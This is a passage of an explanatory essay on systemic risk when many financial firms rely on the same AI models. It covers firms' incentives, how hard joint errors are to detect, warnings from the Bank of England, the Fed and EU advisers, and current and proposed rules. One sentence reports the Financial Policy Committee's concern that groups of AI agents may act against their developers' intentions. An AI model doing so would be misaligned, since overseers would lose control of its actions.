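The conflict disappears when the firm that chooses the model also bears the cost of joint failure. A banking group that owns both lenders comes closer to this because it counts both lenders' shares of *D*, though it does not bear the harm to businesses that cannot borrow. Competition can have a similar effect. The lender with model B would choose it for its own profit if it could earn more than $515,000 in extra business on each day that only its rival failed.

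Competition can also push firms towards the same model. Customers and shareholders may forgive a lender for an error that every other lender made, and a government may rescue banks only when many are in trouble. A firm that expects to suffer less if its rivals fail at the same time has a further reason to buy the model they use.

Suppliers have mixed motives. The developer of model A would lose sales after a widely publicised joint failure, and it can see errors across all its customers if they report them. But it also earns more as its market share grows, and it cannot see failures that its model shares with a rival's.

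An insurer that covers many users of one model has a stronger interest in diversity, because all of them may claim at once. Suppose it insures 100 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 2% chance of a claim per year. The expected annual cost is $2 million whether or not the firms fail together. If they fail independently, claims exceed $6 million less than once in 200 years. If they all fail together, the insurer owes $100 million about once in 50 years. It could charge lower premiums to firms that use a less common model, which would give them some of the benefit they create for others. But insurers also profit from selling cover against the risks they warn about.

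Insurance may also move the risk to insurers rather than reduce it. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) recommend that authorities watch for insurers that build up large, concentrated exposures to AI failures. The report is by a scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole.

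### What no firm can see alone

A lender can't tell from its own records how often it would fail together with others. Suppose two lenders judge the same 1,000 applications and each makes 20 errors. Each knows that its error rate is 2%, but they may have made all 20 errors on the same applications or have no errors in common. To find out, somebody has to match the two sets of records case by case, and competitors have little reason to show one another their mistakes.

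Even if the lenders were willing, each might wait for somebody else to pay. A joint test that costs $1 million and saves each of 20 lenders $100,000 is worth twice its price, but no lender would fund it alone.

Shared incident reports are cheaper, but they reveal large joint failures much better than small ones. Suppose each firm reports 30% of its failures, independently of the others. If two firms fail together, both report it only 9% of the time, but if ten fail together, at least two report it 85% of the time. The reports must also include the date, the model version and the kind of case, or nobody will notice that they describe the same fault. Estimating the correlation also requires the number of cases that every firm handled correctly, which the reports don't show because firms report only failures.

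Joint stress tests can show whether firms influence one another. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described such tests in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June 2026 (Breeden 2026). Her example is a simulation with several rounds, in which market participants respond to a shock, learn what the others did and respond again. The rounds could help to distinguish a common cause from a cascade. If three of ten lenders stop lending in the first round, before they know what the others have done, they are reacting to a common cause. If five more stop after they hear about those three, and would not have stopped otherwise, their failure is a cascade. Firms could run their actual agents in such a test instead of asking managers what they would do.

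Firms can monitor their agents between tests by pooling statistics. Kohli's proposal shows that they can combine their agents' total trades without disclosing each client's trades. The combined totals would show whether agents were acting together, but not why.

### Warnings from financial authorities

Central banks and their advisers have warned of correlated AI failure since at least 2025. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used model, or one corrupt data update, could make many institutions fail at once. Traditional stress tests would largely miss this because they trace losses through what banks owe one another, and two banks that use the same faulty model may owe each other nothing.

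They also point out that the problem is older than AI. Four suppliers already provide more than half of financial firms' risk-management systems, and risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks. The report links the similarity of models to four of five general sources of financial crises but does not estimate the size of any of these effects. Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability* reports a similar warning from Canada's securities regulators that heavy reliance on a few models could worsen volatility.

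In her June speech, Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify market movements in a crisis if they all respond to a trigger in the same way. She added that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, applied the argument to bank deposits in a speech on 16 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he said that customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves, whereas an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a bank run could develop within minutes, before the bank or its regulators could respond. The withdrawals would have a common cause if the agents all reacted to the same interest rate, and the run would also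 be a cascade if some agents withdrew because others had.

Barr, speaking for himself, asked for controls on individual agents, including explicit customer consent for each action. Requiring consent would mainly prevent unauthorised transfers, but it might also slow a run, because each customer would have to confirm before the money moved.

CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The worries the article cites are cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure is little evidence of concern about correlated agents.

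The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, met three days after Barr's speech. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) connects joint failure mainly with cyberattacks and outages. Freely downloadable AI models could help attackers find a weakness that many firms share, and recent failures at Google Cloud and Microsoft had shown that problems at one provider can disrupt many firms at once. The committee also noted that groups of agents may act against their developers' intentions as they take on more complex tasks.

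### Studies under way

The Bank of England is also trying to measure the risk. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and recommended stress tests specific to AI. Breeden's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), described simulations to find out when trading agents herd and whether changing their goals could prevent it. She also reported that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly.

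The Bank's partners in this work are Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented it as a research question, not a proposed rule. She also asked whether regulated firms should be able to take over one another's basic services during a disruption, or keep a completely separate backup. Such a backup would help against a shared fault only if it used a different model.

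Some of the Bank's other work brings competitors together. A consortium of firms, technology companies and academics is studying dependence on a few model providers and the faster spread of market shocks through AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that members' discussions don't indicate future policy. In July 2026 the Bank launched a forum in which the most important financial firms share their experience of the latest AI models. Its stated purpose is to exchange general lessons. These could reveal a common fault but would not supply the matched records needed to calculate how often firms err together.

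According to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests, with an emphasis on disruption at several firms at once.

### What the rules cover

From 18 March 2027, new rules will require UK financial firms to report which outside suppliers they depend on. The Financial Policy Committee expects the reports to show where many firms rely on the same supplier. But two firms with different suppliers may still have models that make the same mistakes.

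The UK also has rules for "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten financial stability. Regulators completed these rules in November 2024. If the Treasury designated an AI developer under them, regulators would oversee the services it supplies to financial firms. By April 2026 the Treasury had designated no company, and the Treasury Committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Financial Policy Committee said in November that the rules would only partially address some of the risks from advanced AI.

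Reuters reported that Breeden's June speech signalled a need for AI-specific rules, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing ones were enough (Seers, 2026). Breeden herself said only that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed".

Cecchetti and colleagues concluded in late 2025 that existing EU law on AI would not prevent most of the systemic risks they had identified. In their view, the AI Act focuses on protecting individuals, though it could help indirectly, because banning a risky use also prevents many firms from making the same mistake in that use. The EU's law on digital resilience in finance covers critical technology suppliers, but according to their report it applies only to the suppliers' cloud services and does not consider the systemic risks they create. Financial authorities also have no direct power over AI developers, most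 of which are based outside the EU.

Cecchetti and colleagues propose that AI providers should have "skin in the game", meaning they would lose money if their systems caused harm. They also propose that firms be required to show that they understand the AI they use. Both ideas require the law to be clear about who is responsible for what an AI system does.

To apply the first idea to the two lenders, a regulator could charge each of them slightly more than $515,000 whenever both failed on the same day. A lender whose rival used A would then prefer B. But the lenders would still have to coordinate, because if both moved to B they would fail together on 3% of days. A lender that has just failed may be unable to pay, so the regulator might require lenders to set money aside beforehand.

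In the example of the five firms, financial rules would cover only the lender and the insurer, because the manufacturer, the carrier and the advertising agency have no financial supervisor. A bank regulator could require the lender to check the purchasing agent's claims, but it could not require the manufacturer to correct the agent.

### The case against early rules

A regulator that acts now would be acting on thin evidence. Many of the results on correlated trading come from simulations, and Breeden's letter reported no use of advanced AI that yet endangered the financial system. The right decision also depends on figures that nobody has measured. In the example of the two lenders, if the models err independently, switching to B is worthwhile when a joint failure does more than $515,000 of extra harm. If A and B err together on 1% of days, the threshold rises to $1 million, and at 1.9%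 of days it rises to $10 million. If B errs whenever A does, switching only adds failures.

The harm from using the weaker model is more certain than the benefit. If a rule moves half of 1,000 lenders from model A to the weaker model B, an average of 25 fail each day instead of 20. Some of the harm from the extra failures falls on borrowers, even if no joint failure would ever have harmed them.

Waiting for a serious joint failure is also risky, because firms may not be able to change AI providers quickly afterwards. Cecchetti and colleagues note that changing providers is expensive, and they recommend introducing rules in stages. They are less clear about how much has to change, concluding both that existing financial tools will probably be enough after adjustment and that dependence on a few providers and similar models may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. Reporting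 requirements and joint tests are easier to justify early than a limit on market share, because they produce the missing evidence without forcing anyone to use a weaker model.

A rule can also create the similarity it is meant to prevent. Suppose ten lenders receive the same bad recommendation from a shared model. If each has its own check that catches 80% of such errors, independently of the others, an average of two lenders act on the recommendation, and all ten do so about once in 10 million cases. If a regulator replaces these checks with a single one that catches 90%, the average falls to one lender, but all ten act on the recommendation in 10% of cases.

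Regulators can reduce this danger by specifying the result they want and letting firms choose how to achieve it, as the UK authorities did in the cyber-resilience proposals they published for consultation on 19 November 2026. This approach preserves differences between firms only if they choose different controls, and many might buy the same one from the same supplier.
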